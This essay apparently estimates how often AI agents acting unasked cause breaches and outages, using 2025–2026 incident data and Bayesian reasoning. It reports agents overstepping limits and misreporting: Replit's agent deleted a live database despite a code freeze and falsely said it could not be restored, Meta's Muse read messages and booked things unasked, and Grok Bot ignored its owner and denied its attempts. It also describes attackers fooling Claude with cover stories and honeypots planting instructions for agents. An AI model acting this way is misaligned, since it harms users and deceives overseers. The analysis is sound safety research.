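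Verizon's classification has three kinds of actor: external, internal and partner (a supplier, for example). The external category includes acts of God, "Mother Nature" and random chance, but AI has no category of its own. An analyst classifying the Hugging Face break-in would presumably count OpenAI's agents as external actors, the same category as ransomware gangs. If a company's own agent leaked customer records, the analyst might record an internal actor or an error by whoever set it up.

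Nobody examined the report's 22,345 breaches in a way that could have counted those in which an AI acted on its own, and the probability of detecting such a case might be close to zero. It would therefore be wrong to treat the report as having found no such cases and use the rule of three to put an upper bound of 0.013% on their share.

### Why systems go down

*Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports the Uptime Institute's surveys of data centre operators about outages. In a survey from early 2026, 23% of 403 respondents named networking as their most common cause of IT outages over three years. Another 21% named power, 18% IT systems and software, 10% an outside IT provider and 8% cooling, while 19% had had no outages. A 2025 survey asked what caused the most recent serious outage at the data centre itself, and 45% of the 96 operators who answered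 that question named power, far more than any other cause.

Respondents who had suffered major network or software outages could pick up to three root causes.

| Root cause | Network outages | System and software outages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty configuration or change | 41% | 51% |
| Software or firmware fault | 29% | 53% |
| Hardware failure | 34% | 38% |
| Cyberattack (for software, any security issue) | 9% | 15% |

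Human error isn't in the table because Uptime treats it as a contributing factor. If a generator fails to start after sloppy maintenance, Uptime records the outage as a power problem. When asked directly, 92% of respondents said human error had contributed at least a little to their serious outages.

The survey answers are anonymous and come from people who may not know the full story, and the samples are small (122 for the network column, 74 for the software one). Uptime also tracks outages reported in the news (122 in 2025), but rates the accuracy of that evidence as "poor". The analysis mentions AI mainly as a strain on power and cooling. Donnellan and colleagues say that AI could introduce software errors in future, but the surveys' published cause categories don't include an AI acting without being asked. If an agent deployed a bad setting, the respondent would most likely choose "configuration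 or change".

### What the widest class supports

Even with these gaps, the figures support a very low starting estimate for the share of breaches caused by AI acting on its own. About ten unsanctioned intrusions are publicly known from 2026, along with the dozens of third parties that OpenAI's agents affected. Ten intrusions would equal about 0.05% of 22,000 breaches, and a hundred would equal about 0.5%. This comparison is crude because the intrusions and the breaches come from different years and both counts omit unreported cases. But it would take more than 200 such intrusions to reach 1%.

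An investigator who knows only that a breach happened should therefore look for criminals first. After an outage, the investigator should first ask what somebody changed recently.

The class is misleading in two ways, and the more obvious is that its data is old. Verizon's cases date from November 2024 to October 2025, so the newest happened more than seven months before the Australian break-in. If agent activity doubles every four months, as assumed earlier, it would have grown about 27-fold between the middle of that period and December 2026. If agents went astray at a constant rate and the number of other breaches held steady, a share of one in 100,000 in Verizon's data would by now be about one in 3,700, which is much larger but still small.

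The other problem is that the class's average includes targets that agents never touch. The known intrusions hit places that held something useful for an agent's task, such as an AI platform or a public statistics site. Manufacturers are among the largest groups of victims in Verizon's data, with 2,713 breaches, and most of them hold nothing that would help an agent taking a test.

Suppose AI agents acting unasked cause 20 of 20,000 breaches, and all 20 are among the 200 breaches at sites that agents have reason to visit. They then cause 0.1% of breaches overall, but 10% at those sites and none elsewhere, so the overall figure is wrong for both groups. The shares due to ordinary causes also vary a lot between industries. Insiders cause 5% of breaches in manufacturing and 22% in education.

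### A false alarm in Illinois

People have mistaken ordinary faults for attacks. In November 2011 a pump burned out at a small water utility near Springfield, Illinois, and the control system's logs showed a login from a Russian internet address five months earlier. The state's terrorism and intelligence centre reported that foreign hackers had broken in and destroyed the pump, and news outlets around the world repeated the claim. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security then investigated and found no evidence of an intrusion. A contractor who had helped to set up the system had logged in at the utility's request while on holiday in Russia.

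Pumps wear out all the time, and nothing linked the pump failure at an Illinois water utility to a login from Russia in June. Analysts assumed the login explained the failure because Russian logins are so rare at such a utility that this one looked like strong evidence of an attack.

### Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026

Fifteen years later, almost to the week, the United States had a run of failures that led people to suspect hackers, foreign states and AI. The failures began on 12 November, when Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, went down for almost 24 hours. Parts of Teams and of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, also failed.

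In its final report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) traced the outage to a dormant defect in Windows. The defect affected only a special configuration of the gateway servers that pass traffic to Exchange Online. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) gives Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna's account of its history. Engineers introduced the defect in July with a fix for those servers, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble. Under heavy load, it could make a server stop responding, especially a newer one with many processor cores, but Microsoft's load tests had mostly used weaker machines.

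Three conditions then coincided: an automated system had moved Teams traffic onto the same gateway about 15 hours before the outage, some 14% of the servers were offline, and North American traffic reached its daily peak. As servers froze, the system sent their traffic to the remaining ones, which then froze too. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers had stopped responding, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Microsoft's engineers took about three hours to work out that the problem was a shortage of servers rather than a surge in traffic.

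Microsoft said the outage had nothing to do with cyber activity or AI agents. Its final report also ruled out the use of AI tools, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Microsoft sells AI agents, so it has an interest in saying they were not involved. But its account is specific and explains why the failure happened in November and why it spread.

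The software moved traffic from one server to the next without a person ordering it to. This was conventional automation, though, not an agent choosing its own steps towards a goal. Large computer systems reroute traffic like this every day, so an investigator who finds that "the system did it by itself" has learned almost nothing about whether AI was involved.

### The ground stop of 13 November

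At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time the next day, radar and radio feeds became unreliable at 17 of the FAA's 22 en-route traffic centres. The government stopped departures nationwide until 8:15 p.m. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though the FAA said the stop did not cause all of them. The stop was the third nationwide ground stop in 25 years, according to WSOC-TV's *FAA leader to face Congress*.

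The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told reporters on 14 November that there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related". IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) notes that investigators were still trying to identify the defective equipment at that point. A lack of evidence on the first day of an investigation is only weak evidence that AI was not involved.

Bedford gave a House subcommittee a fuller account on 1 December, based on a preliminary root-cause analysis. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that he blamed a bad installation and an improper configuration. On 21 October, a technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, had tried to install a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and had given up. He came back on 13 November and again had trouble.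 The router couldn't configure itself properly because the fibre-optic line he was connecting had a fault he didn't know about. He forced the installation through, and a flood of signals spread over a backup copper line into the rest of the network. The older equipment was soon receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.

Officials said that technicians had installed the same device at least 68 times before without any problems. That is only a weak reason to look for a more exotic cause, because by the rule of three, 68 clean installations are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4% each. The record may also not have been entirely clean, since a router installed in Texas a few weeks earlier had malfunctioned too.

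The companies involved still disagree about who was at fault. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that L3Harris said on 30 November that two types of router were incompatible. Cisco, which made the older routers, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy both say the two types work together if integrated properly. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose Juniper business made the new one, says its device did what the contractor had configured it to do. The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* reports much of this dispute and adds that Cisco blamed L3Harris for noticing the instability too late. An inspector general is investigating, and in early December the FAA was still evaluating its preliminary analysis.

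The companies' dispute is more useful evidence about whether AI caused the incident than Bedford's early denial. Any of these companies would be better off if a rogue AI were responsible, and L3Harris says it has given the FAA all its logs. Yet they blame each other's routers, configuration and monitoring.

A narrower reference class also suggested an ordinary fault from the start. L3Harris's network had already been at the centre of disruptions around Dallas, Minneapolis and Newark. Rahmanan (2026), in *The FAA's explanation is more terrifying than a cover-up*, cites government auditors who reported that more than three-quarters of the FAA's 138 air traffic control systems had earlier been rated unsustainable or potentially unsustainable. Routine maintenance was enough to stop American aviation, and she remarks that a sophisticated attack would almost be a comfort because it would mean that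 doing so takes expertise.

### The other failures and the search for one cause

Later failures came with much less explanation. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) lists an outage at the payroll software company Workday on 13 November and, on 16 November, a system failure at United Airlines and trouble with JPMorgan Chase's online banking. It attributes the banking problem to a software glitch and gives no cause for United's. None of the companies had blamed an attacker. Apple and a US surveillance agency also had problems that week.

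Homeland Security Secretary Mullin called the incidents unrelated, but he also relayed a theory that they all had the same cause. According to that theory, AI programs that rewrite their own code were overwhelming older systems built for slower speeds.

The AI theory partly fits the FAA's case, where newer equipment did overrun older equipment. But a badly configured router would do the same, so the flood of messages doesn't favour the theory. The theory also implies that some program rewrote its own code shortly before things broke. Microsoft's faulty code had been in place since July, and in Arkansas a technician was manually forcing a router to work. The findings for the two largest outages therefore count heavily against the theory. For United there is hardly any public evidence either way, so the investigator has to rely on the base rate.

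The timing also made people suspicious. Seven failures made the news in roughly a week, counting Apple and the surveillance agency. Uptime counted 122 publicly reported outages in 2025, or about 2.3 a week. If outages occur independently at that rate, the chance of seven or more in a given week is about 1%, so such a week should happen by chance about once every two years. Uptime rated 7% of the 2025 outages as severe, or eight or nine a year. At that rate, one severe outage begins within a day of the previous one about once every five years.

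These figures are rough and probably make the week look stranger than it was. Uptime leaves out minor outages, and after two big failures frighten people, reporters cover small ones they would normally ignore. A week this bad is uncommon, but unrelated failures can produce one.

### Did AI cause the outages indirectly?

Some security specialists made a weaker claim about AI. Models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI now find software flaws faster than developers can safely fix them, and these specialists think the rush to patch is breaking systems. The government's explanation was similar. On 18 November Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said organisations were taking systems offline to patch vulnerabilities, and some did not restart properly when control passed between connected systems. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Outages Test System Resilience as Officials Reject Coordinated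 Attack* (2026) notes that neither the White House nor the FAA linked the outages to AI.

The claim is plausible in general. Verizon tracks how quickly organisations patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and the typical organisation had 16 of these to fix in 2025, up from 11 the year before. But the median time to fix one fully rose from 32 days to 43, so up to the end of 2025 the heavier load was slowing companies down rather than making them rush. The pace may have changed since then.

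Clayton's description fits the two best-documented outages poorly. Microsoft did introduce the defect in a fix, but it rolled that fix out over several weeks, and nothing in its account suggests that an AI found the original problem. Some of Microsoft's servers were offline for planned maintenance, which slightly resembles Clayton's description, but Microsoft says the service would have coped had it not been for the defect. The FAA's router was part of a long-running programme to replace copper wire with fibre. Clayton may have had other failures in mind.

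If the claim is right about some of these outages, it would matter for how quickly companies should install patches and how AI companies should release the flaws their models find. The outages still wouldn't count as AI systems acting on their own, because people would have asked the models to find the flaws and decided to install the patches. In Uptime's survey, such an outage would count as a faulty change.

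## Attacks carried out by AI but directed by people

A person started every attack in this comparison group, so Verizon's analysts would classify them all under external actors, along with other attacks by criminals and spies. But an AI did most of the work, so these are the attacks most similar to an intrusion that an AI starts on its own.

### Anthropic's two cases from 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal, labelled GTG-2002, who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and extort its owners. The attacks potentially affected at least 17 organisations within about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions that included a cover story about authorised security testing and a list of preferred methods. Claude Code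 then scanned the internet for vulnerable systems, collected passwords, helped the criminal move through the victims' networks and chose which data to take. It also studied the victims' finances to work out how much they could pay, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000, but occasionally higher. The only failures Anthropic mentions are some early attempts to disguise malicious programs, which Claude Code then reworked.

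Anthropic didn't estimate what share of this work the AI did, and its descriptions of the criminal's role differ. Jacob Klein, head of its threat intelligence team, said Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *vibe hacking is now a top ai threat*. Less than three months later, the company wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop" in the same operations. Both can be true, since an agent can carry out every stage while a person keeps telling it what to do next. But an analyst who read only one description could easily misjudge how independent the agent was.

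*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a campaign that targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the operators GTG-1002 and considers them a Chinese state-sponsored group. It detected them in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms, and their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually.

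Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attacking, the use of stolen passwords to get deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to take.

The percentage depends heavily on what is counted. The "80–90%" figure describes the workload and is little help in judging who was in charge. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for 1–4 hours and the operator for 2–10 minutes. In another, Claude worked for 2–6 hours and the operator for 5–20 minutes. Measured by time, the operators did only about 3–5% of the work in these examples, but they made nearly all the decisions to go ahead.

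Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, claiming to have passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders could not check much of this account. Anthropic named no victims and published no network addresses or malicious files that defenders could search for in their own logs. It estimated the AI's share from its own analysis of request volumes and timing. Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* disputes Anthropic's description of the attack, arguing that it "wasn't quite autonomous nor fully agentic". But the research firm considers such disclosures important because only AI vendors can see how attackers use their models.

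Forrester would have liked Anthropic to map GTG-1002's campaign to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Anthropic has since pointed out that the catalogue doesn't yet cover an AI that runs a whole attack. GTG-1002 looked like a medium-risk attacker by the number of techniques it used. A mapping would have helped defenders, but it would have left out the AI's role, which made the case unusual.

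People chose the targets in GTG-1002, so it was a human-directed AI attack whether the AI did 90% of the work or 50%. The dispute over the AI's autonomy matters for judging what an agent could do alone, and the human approvals and the AI's invented passwords are good reasons to be cautious about that.

### PromptLock

In the same week as Anthropic's August report, the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had found AI-powered ransomware, which it called PromptLock. According to Help Net Security's *Agentic AI coding assistant helped attacker breach, extort 17 distinct organizations* (2025), the samples were on VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files uploaded by users. PromptLock used a language model to write its own scripts and to decide whether to steal or encrypt the files it found. ESET thought it was probably a proof of concept and not an active threat, and noted that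 a function for destroying files was still inactive.

PromptLock turned out to be a research prototype from New York University's Tandon School of Engineering. The researchers had uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing. The reading list in Piracy Monitor's *Anthropic AI attacked by autonomous AI platform* includes an article the school published on 28 August about research showing that language models could carry out complete ransomware attacks.

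PromptLock was a laboratory experiment with no criminal behind it and no victims, so it doesn't belong in a count of attacks. An analyst who relied on headlines to list AI-run attacks in late August 2025 might have counted it as a second case alongside GTG-2002.

### The campaigns of autumn 2026

A year later, some operators no longer approved each stage. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*, published on 19 October 2026, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used AI agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The hacker's instructions outlined preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. In about three weeks, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at more than 100. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours.

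Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found the campaign while looking for exposed installations of Cairn, an open-source platform for coordinating agents. He could watch the agents because the hacker had left the control panel open to the internet. He had assumed that such agents would need at least some supervision, but changed his mind after seeing this case. When the agents found no weakness in one large company's main application, they searched for related systems, found a control panel and spent hours on trial and error until, by their own account, they got in.

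Fagerland put the cost at roughly $5,000, or $50 per break-in. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that this is an estimate rather than a confirmed bill, and that it is hard to tell which models the hacker used. NorForge also estimates that the average task, including failures, cost about $5, according to The Ritz Herald's *One Hacker, $5,000, More Than 100 Breaches*. At that price, an attacker has little reason to choose targets carefully.

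The evidence here is better than for GTG-1002. Reuters reviewed the hacker's activity and independently identified victims. The farm-equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and two smaller businesses each acknowledged an incident. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the agents took.

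Softprom's *AI-Agent Cyberattacks* describes a less successful campaign in 2026, in which another operator started an agent with a single command and pointed it at about 460 targets. The autonomous attempts mostly failed where systems were up to date or required a login. The operator carried out most of the confirmed break-ins manually, so the number of targets an agent is given is a poor guide to how many it can breach.

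In October 2026 the security company Symantec described an agent designed to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, from finding targets to stealing passwords and installing software that mines cryptocurrency. Its researchers had captured the agent's full instructions that summer with a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). The agent was looking for exposed AI models to run on at their owners' expense. The decoy did not execute the attacker's tools, so the instructions show what someone built the agent to do but not whether it ever succeeded.

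ARTEX is the tool that worries the authorities most. A user called Autumn-27 published it on the code-sharing site GitHub on 26 July 2026. The operator sets a goal, and agents plan and carry out the steps. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that the tool was meant for authorized security testing, but that criminals and spies began using it within weeks. Its author withdrew it in October, after users had made more than 12,000 copies of the code.

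On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had used ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing framework, since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals and many other kinds of organisation (Infosecurity Magazine, *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, 2026). Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. ARTEX has no model of its own, and attackers mostly connect it to cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These models show no observable guardrails when someone presents the work as security testing.

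Counts of victims of the AI hacking tool ARTEX vary widely because they mix attempted attacks with breaches. One group used ARTEX to attack customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a backup service. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 customers whose systems were compromised, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attackers gained access to more than 2,250 customers, but that figure refers to attempted sign-ins, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks, Hospitals* (2026).

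Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, used ARTEX AI agents against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) says the group breached about 140 of them and attributes the figure to the security company CrowdStrike. But Help Net Security reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside only nine, and that a human operator directed the agents at key points.

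| Attack | Targeted | Known to be breached | What people decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTG-2002 (2025) | Not published | At least 17 | The purpose and preferred methods |
| GTG-1002 (2025) | About 30 | A handful | The targets, and whether to go ahead at each stage |
| Cairn campaign against online shops (2026) | More than 1,200 sites | More than 100 | The kind of target and preferred tactics |
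| Vapor Panda with ARTEX (2026) | More than 200 | At least 9 | Key choices during the attacks |
| ConnectWise customers with ARTEX (2026) | More than 2,250 | At least 162 | Not published |

The three attacks from 2026 account for at least 271 breached organisations. The Israeli firm Gambit Security documented two more series of AI-assisted attacks in August and September, with 7 and 25 victims, which brings the total to about 300. South Korean police have also arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of them carried out with ARTEX. If all of those attacks succeeded, the total is close to 400.

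That would be a little under 2% of the 22,000 breaches in Verizon's report, and 30 to 40 times the ten or so publicly known unsanctioned intrusions. The ratio could fall below ten if each of the dozens of third parties that OpenAI's agents affected counts as a separate intrusion. These figures are rough, partly because about half of the 300 come from a single compromised supplier. The Cairn campaign is known only because the hacker left a control panel exposed, so attacks by more careful operators are probably missing from the count.

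Attacks of this kind have clearly become more common, though. Anthropic's report on the misuse of its models in September 2026 covers 37 labelled groups or operations, although some may not have broken into anything.

### Measuring the share of attack traffic

Victim counts depend on which attackers get caught. Researchers have tried to measure AI attacks more directly with honeypots, which are decoy systems that record whoever attacks them.

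Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, ran the best-known study of this kind for Palisade Research, a group that studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems. They set up deliberately vulnerable servers at ten internet addresses and added messages to the text shown to visitors, such as the login banner, asking language models to enter an unusual command. A conventional bot would ignore the request because it can't understand it. A person could follow it but would need several seconds to read it and type a reply. In Reworr and Volkov's tests, AI agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds.

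Over about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempted attacks, eight of which may have come from AI agents. One of the two examples that Reworr and Volkov describe was probably not an agent. They suspected that a person had followed the hidden request, because the visitor often took more than ten seconds between commands.

Eight in 8.1 million attempts is about one in a million. With so few cases, chance alone means the underlying average could be anywhere from about three to 16 over the same period. A larger problem is that the figure measures attempts rather than breaches. Most attacks on an open server come from simple bots, and a single bot can make thousands of attempts, while a capable agent might get in after a few dozen. Agents could therefore account for a far higher share of breaches than of attempts. The study also covered only one kind of server and missed any agent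 that ignored the hidden messages.

The newer honeypot reports from Symantec and Amazon establish that attackers are using agents, but neither gives a percentage to compare with Palisade's. Symantec's decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but that count includes all traffic, not just agents. Amazon's decoys captured records from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November 2026. IBTimes UK reports that Amazon had only moderate confidence that the tool was ARTEX and could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere.

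Palisade's test would now be harder to repeat, because developers increasingly train agents to resist planted instructions. Agents can also learn to avoid honeypots, which will tend to undercount those that do. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack agent that correctly identified honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions included specific clues, compared with 19% without them.

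Pasquini and colleagues use a method that doesn't rely on tricking the agent. They built decoy services that require an informative response before handing over what the intruder wants. One requires a written record of a change before it releases a set of passwords. Different models write such records differently, and some give their names when asked. By combining both kinds of evidence, they identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. In a separate experiment, they identified the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, in 92% of runs with four candidates. When they told agents to give a false name, the writing still contained useful clues.

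This identifies the software behind an attack, but not who started it or whether anyone did. A criminal may be using the same model as a researcher whose agent has strayed from its task. The writing test also assigns each intruder to the closest match among the models it covers, so it would mislabel an unreleased model like the one involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Recognizing the harness is more helpful, since ARTEX usually indicates an operator with a target in mind. But it isn't conclusive, because a researcher's ARTEX agent broke into the software company WorkOS by accident.

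### Two opposite effects on the estimate

Human-directed attacks show that an AI can carry out most or all of a break-in, which makes it more plausible that one could do so unasked. But they also mean that the traces an agent leaves could come from an attack a person directed, which makes those traces weaker evidence that the AI acted on its own.

To see how large the first effect can be, we can split the prior into two parts:

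P(unsanctioned intrusion) = P(agents are able) × P(an agent does it unasked, if able)

Suppose that before these campaigns an analyst thought there was a 20% chance that agents could complete an intrusion alone. If they could, the analyst expected unsanctioned intrusions by agents to make up 0.05% of breaches, in line with the ten or so known cases. The prior probability that a given breach was one of these is then 0.2 × 0.05%, or 0.01%. The campaigns showed that agents are able, which raises the prior to 0.05%. They can't raise it further, because they aren't evidence of how often agents break in unasked. The operators of GTG-1002 even had to deceive Claude to get it to cooperate.

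For the second effect, suppose the victim's logs show several requests a second for hours on end, with each step adapting to what the last one found. Say that any AI-run intrusion has a 90% chance of leaving such a trace, whoever or whatever set it off, and that other breaches have a 0.1% chance. If h is the share of human-directed AI attacks among all breaches that aren't unsanctioned intrusions, the likelihood ratio for an unsanctioned intrusion is

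0.9 / (0.9h + 0.001(1 − h))

Before the campaigns, let h be 0.01%. Afterwards, let it be 2%, close to the rough count for 2026. The other inputs are invented.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-directed AI attacks as a share of other breaches | 0.01% | 2% |
| Chance of the trace if no agent acted unasked | 0.11% | 1.9% |
| Likelihood ratio for an unsanctioned intrusion | about 830 | about 47 |
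| Prior probability of an unsanctioned intrusion | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Probability after seeing the trace | about 8% | about 2% |

An unsanctioned intrusion is now five times as probable as before when the investigator knows only that a breach occurred. But it is less than a third as probable as before when the breach has machine-speed traces, because the likelihood ratio fell by a factor of about 17 while the prior rose only fivefold.

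The most likely alternative to an AI acting on its own has also changed. Before the campaigns, there was about an 85% probability that the trace was a false alarm from conventional software. After them, there is a 93% probability that a person directed an AI to attack the victim. The trace is now good evidence that an AI was involved, but it does little to show that the AI acted without human direction.

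The direction of this result is fairly robust to the analyst's earlier view of what agents could do. With the other numbers unchanged, only someone who had thought there was less than about a 6% chance that agents were capable enough would now assign a higher probability to an unsanctioned intrusion after seeing the trace. The result is more sensitive to how distinctive the trace is. If 5% of ordinary breaches left similar traces, the likelihood ratio would fall only from about 18 to 13, and the fivefold rise in the prior would outweigh that fall, reversing the result. The same problem arises when an investigator's only evidence is a high request rate, which a simple script can also produce.

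Evidence that an intrusion ran at machine speed has never helped investigators tell whether a person directed the AI or it acted on its own, but this hardly mattered when human-directed AI attacks were rare. Mondaq's *OpenAI's Second Agent Incident Expands The Conversation* describes how Hugging Face recognized that an autonomous agent had broken in before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. Based on the shares in the table, an investigator at the same stage today should start from odds of about 40 to one that a person sent the agent.

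A lack of visible human steering shouldn't change those odds much either. GTG-1002's operators had to approve each new stage, so a victim with good logs might have noticed pauses. But the hacker behind the Cairn campaign wrote only a few lines at the start, on a machine the victims never saw, and then left the agents to work for a day at a time.

The intruder's actions after gaining access are more informative. A ransom demand or a cryptocurrency miner is much more likely if someone wanted money, while an intruder that ignored customer records and looked only for the answers to an AI test would suggest an agent trying to complete a task. Records from the company that hosts the model could settle the question, since they may include the agent's instructions. An account name alone could mislead, because an agent like the one Symantec captured runs on other people's models. Investigators might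 trace a criminal's attack to a company whose access had been stolen and wrongly conclude that the company's own agent had acted on its own.

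## Agent mishaps in everyday use

An agent that has a company's passwords can cause an outage or leak data without breaking into anything. An investigator who searches the logs for an intruder will find only an authorised account doing something destructive.

### Deleted data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, an online community for software founders, was building software with an agent from the coding platform Replit when it deleted his live database. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing. He had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). After the deletion, the agent told him that he couldn't restore the data, but Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025)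 reports that he recovered it himself.

Lemkin had told the agent not to make changes, but nothing in the software enforced this, because Replit did not yet automatically separate live databases from development databases. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible, and the company began separating the two kinds of database.

The agent's explanation was that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will write something plausible, and this one had already been wrong about the recovery.

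Other agents have deleted data that no one had clearly told them to leave alone. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes a user who told Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear a cache. The agent ran a delete command on the whole drive instead of one project folder, and erased years of photographs and client work. In another case, Claude Code ran a command that destroyed a live system, including a database with two and a half years of students' submissions. The commands worked, so both agents had the access they needed.

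### Meta's Muse and xAI's Grok Bot

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a consumer agent that answers emails, books appointments and shops. Two months later, Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described things Muse had done unasked. The Straits Times published the investigation as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. Muse reminded one employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she did not recall connecting to the agent.

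Reuters then tried to reproduce this with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. When testers asked Muse to read Signal messages, it did so on an Android phone through its permission to see notifications, and on an Apple laptop through accessibility and screenshot tools. An iPhone blocked the request. IBTimes UK points out in *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* that Muse did not break Signal's encryption, because the messages were already readable on the device. Because the testers asked Muse to read the messages, the tests show that it can do so but are little help in estimating how often it does so unasked.

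Meta disputes that Muse overstepped and says Muse reaches other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. A Meta employee had found notification access switched on by default, while Google says Android users have to grant it deliberately. The classification of the case would therefore depend on whether the classifier asks if Muse had permission or if the user expected it to read her messages.

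An earlier complaint fits Meta's account less well. Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc., found that Muse was copying the message database on his Mac and had reached row 187,462. According to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*, such copying should require full disk access, which he had not given it. Muse had told him that it was reading only incoming notifications.

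Some other reports about Muse may not describe security incidents. One employee was chatting with it about fishing weather when it sent him two bank balances, though he had never shared an account. Reuters couldn't establish whether the figures belonged to somebody else or Muse had made them up. Meta says many such messages were inventions. A member of its own AI team blamed instructions that pushed Muse to write to people between sessions, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA, accedió a* (2026). If the balances were invented, no bank details leaked, and counting the episode as a breach would inflate the estimate. Employees also reported more concrete losses, saying Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission and signed one of them up for dog insurance at $888 a month instead of $200.

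In another case, two of xAI's Grok Bot agents tried 31 times in five days, without success, to get into email, calendars and other apps on staff accounts at NewCore, a company that sells security for AI agents. One carried on even though its owner told it four times not to act on its own, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. The bot denied what it had done and found no record of the attempts when it checked its history. The setting that let it act unprompted was on by default, and xAI later gave administrators a way to turn it off.

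Replit's agent, Muse and Grok Bot all gave false or misleading accounts of what had happened. An investigator who suspects a mishap needs the platform's logs and should treat the agent's account only as a lead.

### How the databases count

The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, groups all coverage of one event under a single entry. The Replit deletion is Incident 1152 and has five reports attached, so counting reports instead of entries would count it five times. If the database numbers its entries consecutively, it had collected only about 1,150 incidents of every kind by then. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that databases of this type favour events that are novel, emotive or measurably harmful. Journalists are more likely to cover an agent that deletes a founder's database during a code freeze than one that wastes somebody's afternoon.

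The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses software to find and label news coverage for its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A hazard is something that could plausibly cause harm but hasn't yet. The monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in mid-November 2026, up from about 14,783 in May, an increase of roughly 22 entries a day.

Very few of the entries concern agents that acted without being asked. Of the 20 newest entries in mid-November, seven were hazards, including a forecast of job losses in Germany and Norway's limits on new data centres. Most of the rest were frauds, privacy breaches and other harms in which either people used AI or an AI product failed. One was an agent mishap, in which Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes during a routine edit, though he got them back. Another was the June break-in at the Australian government website,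 which appeared under 10 November because the government had just announced a new regulator.

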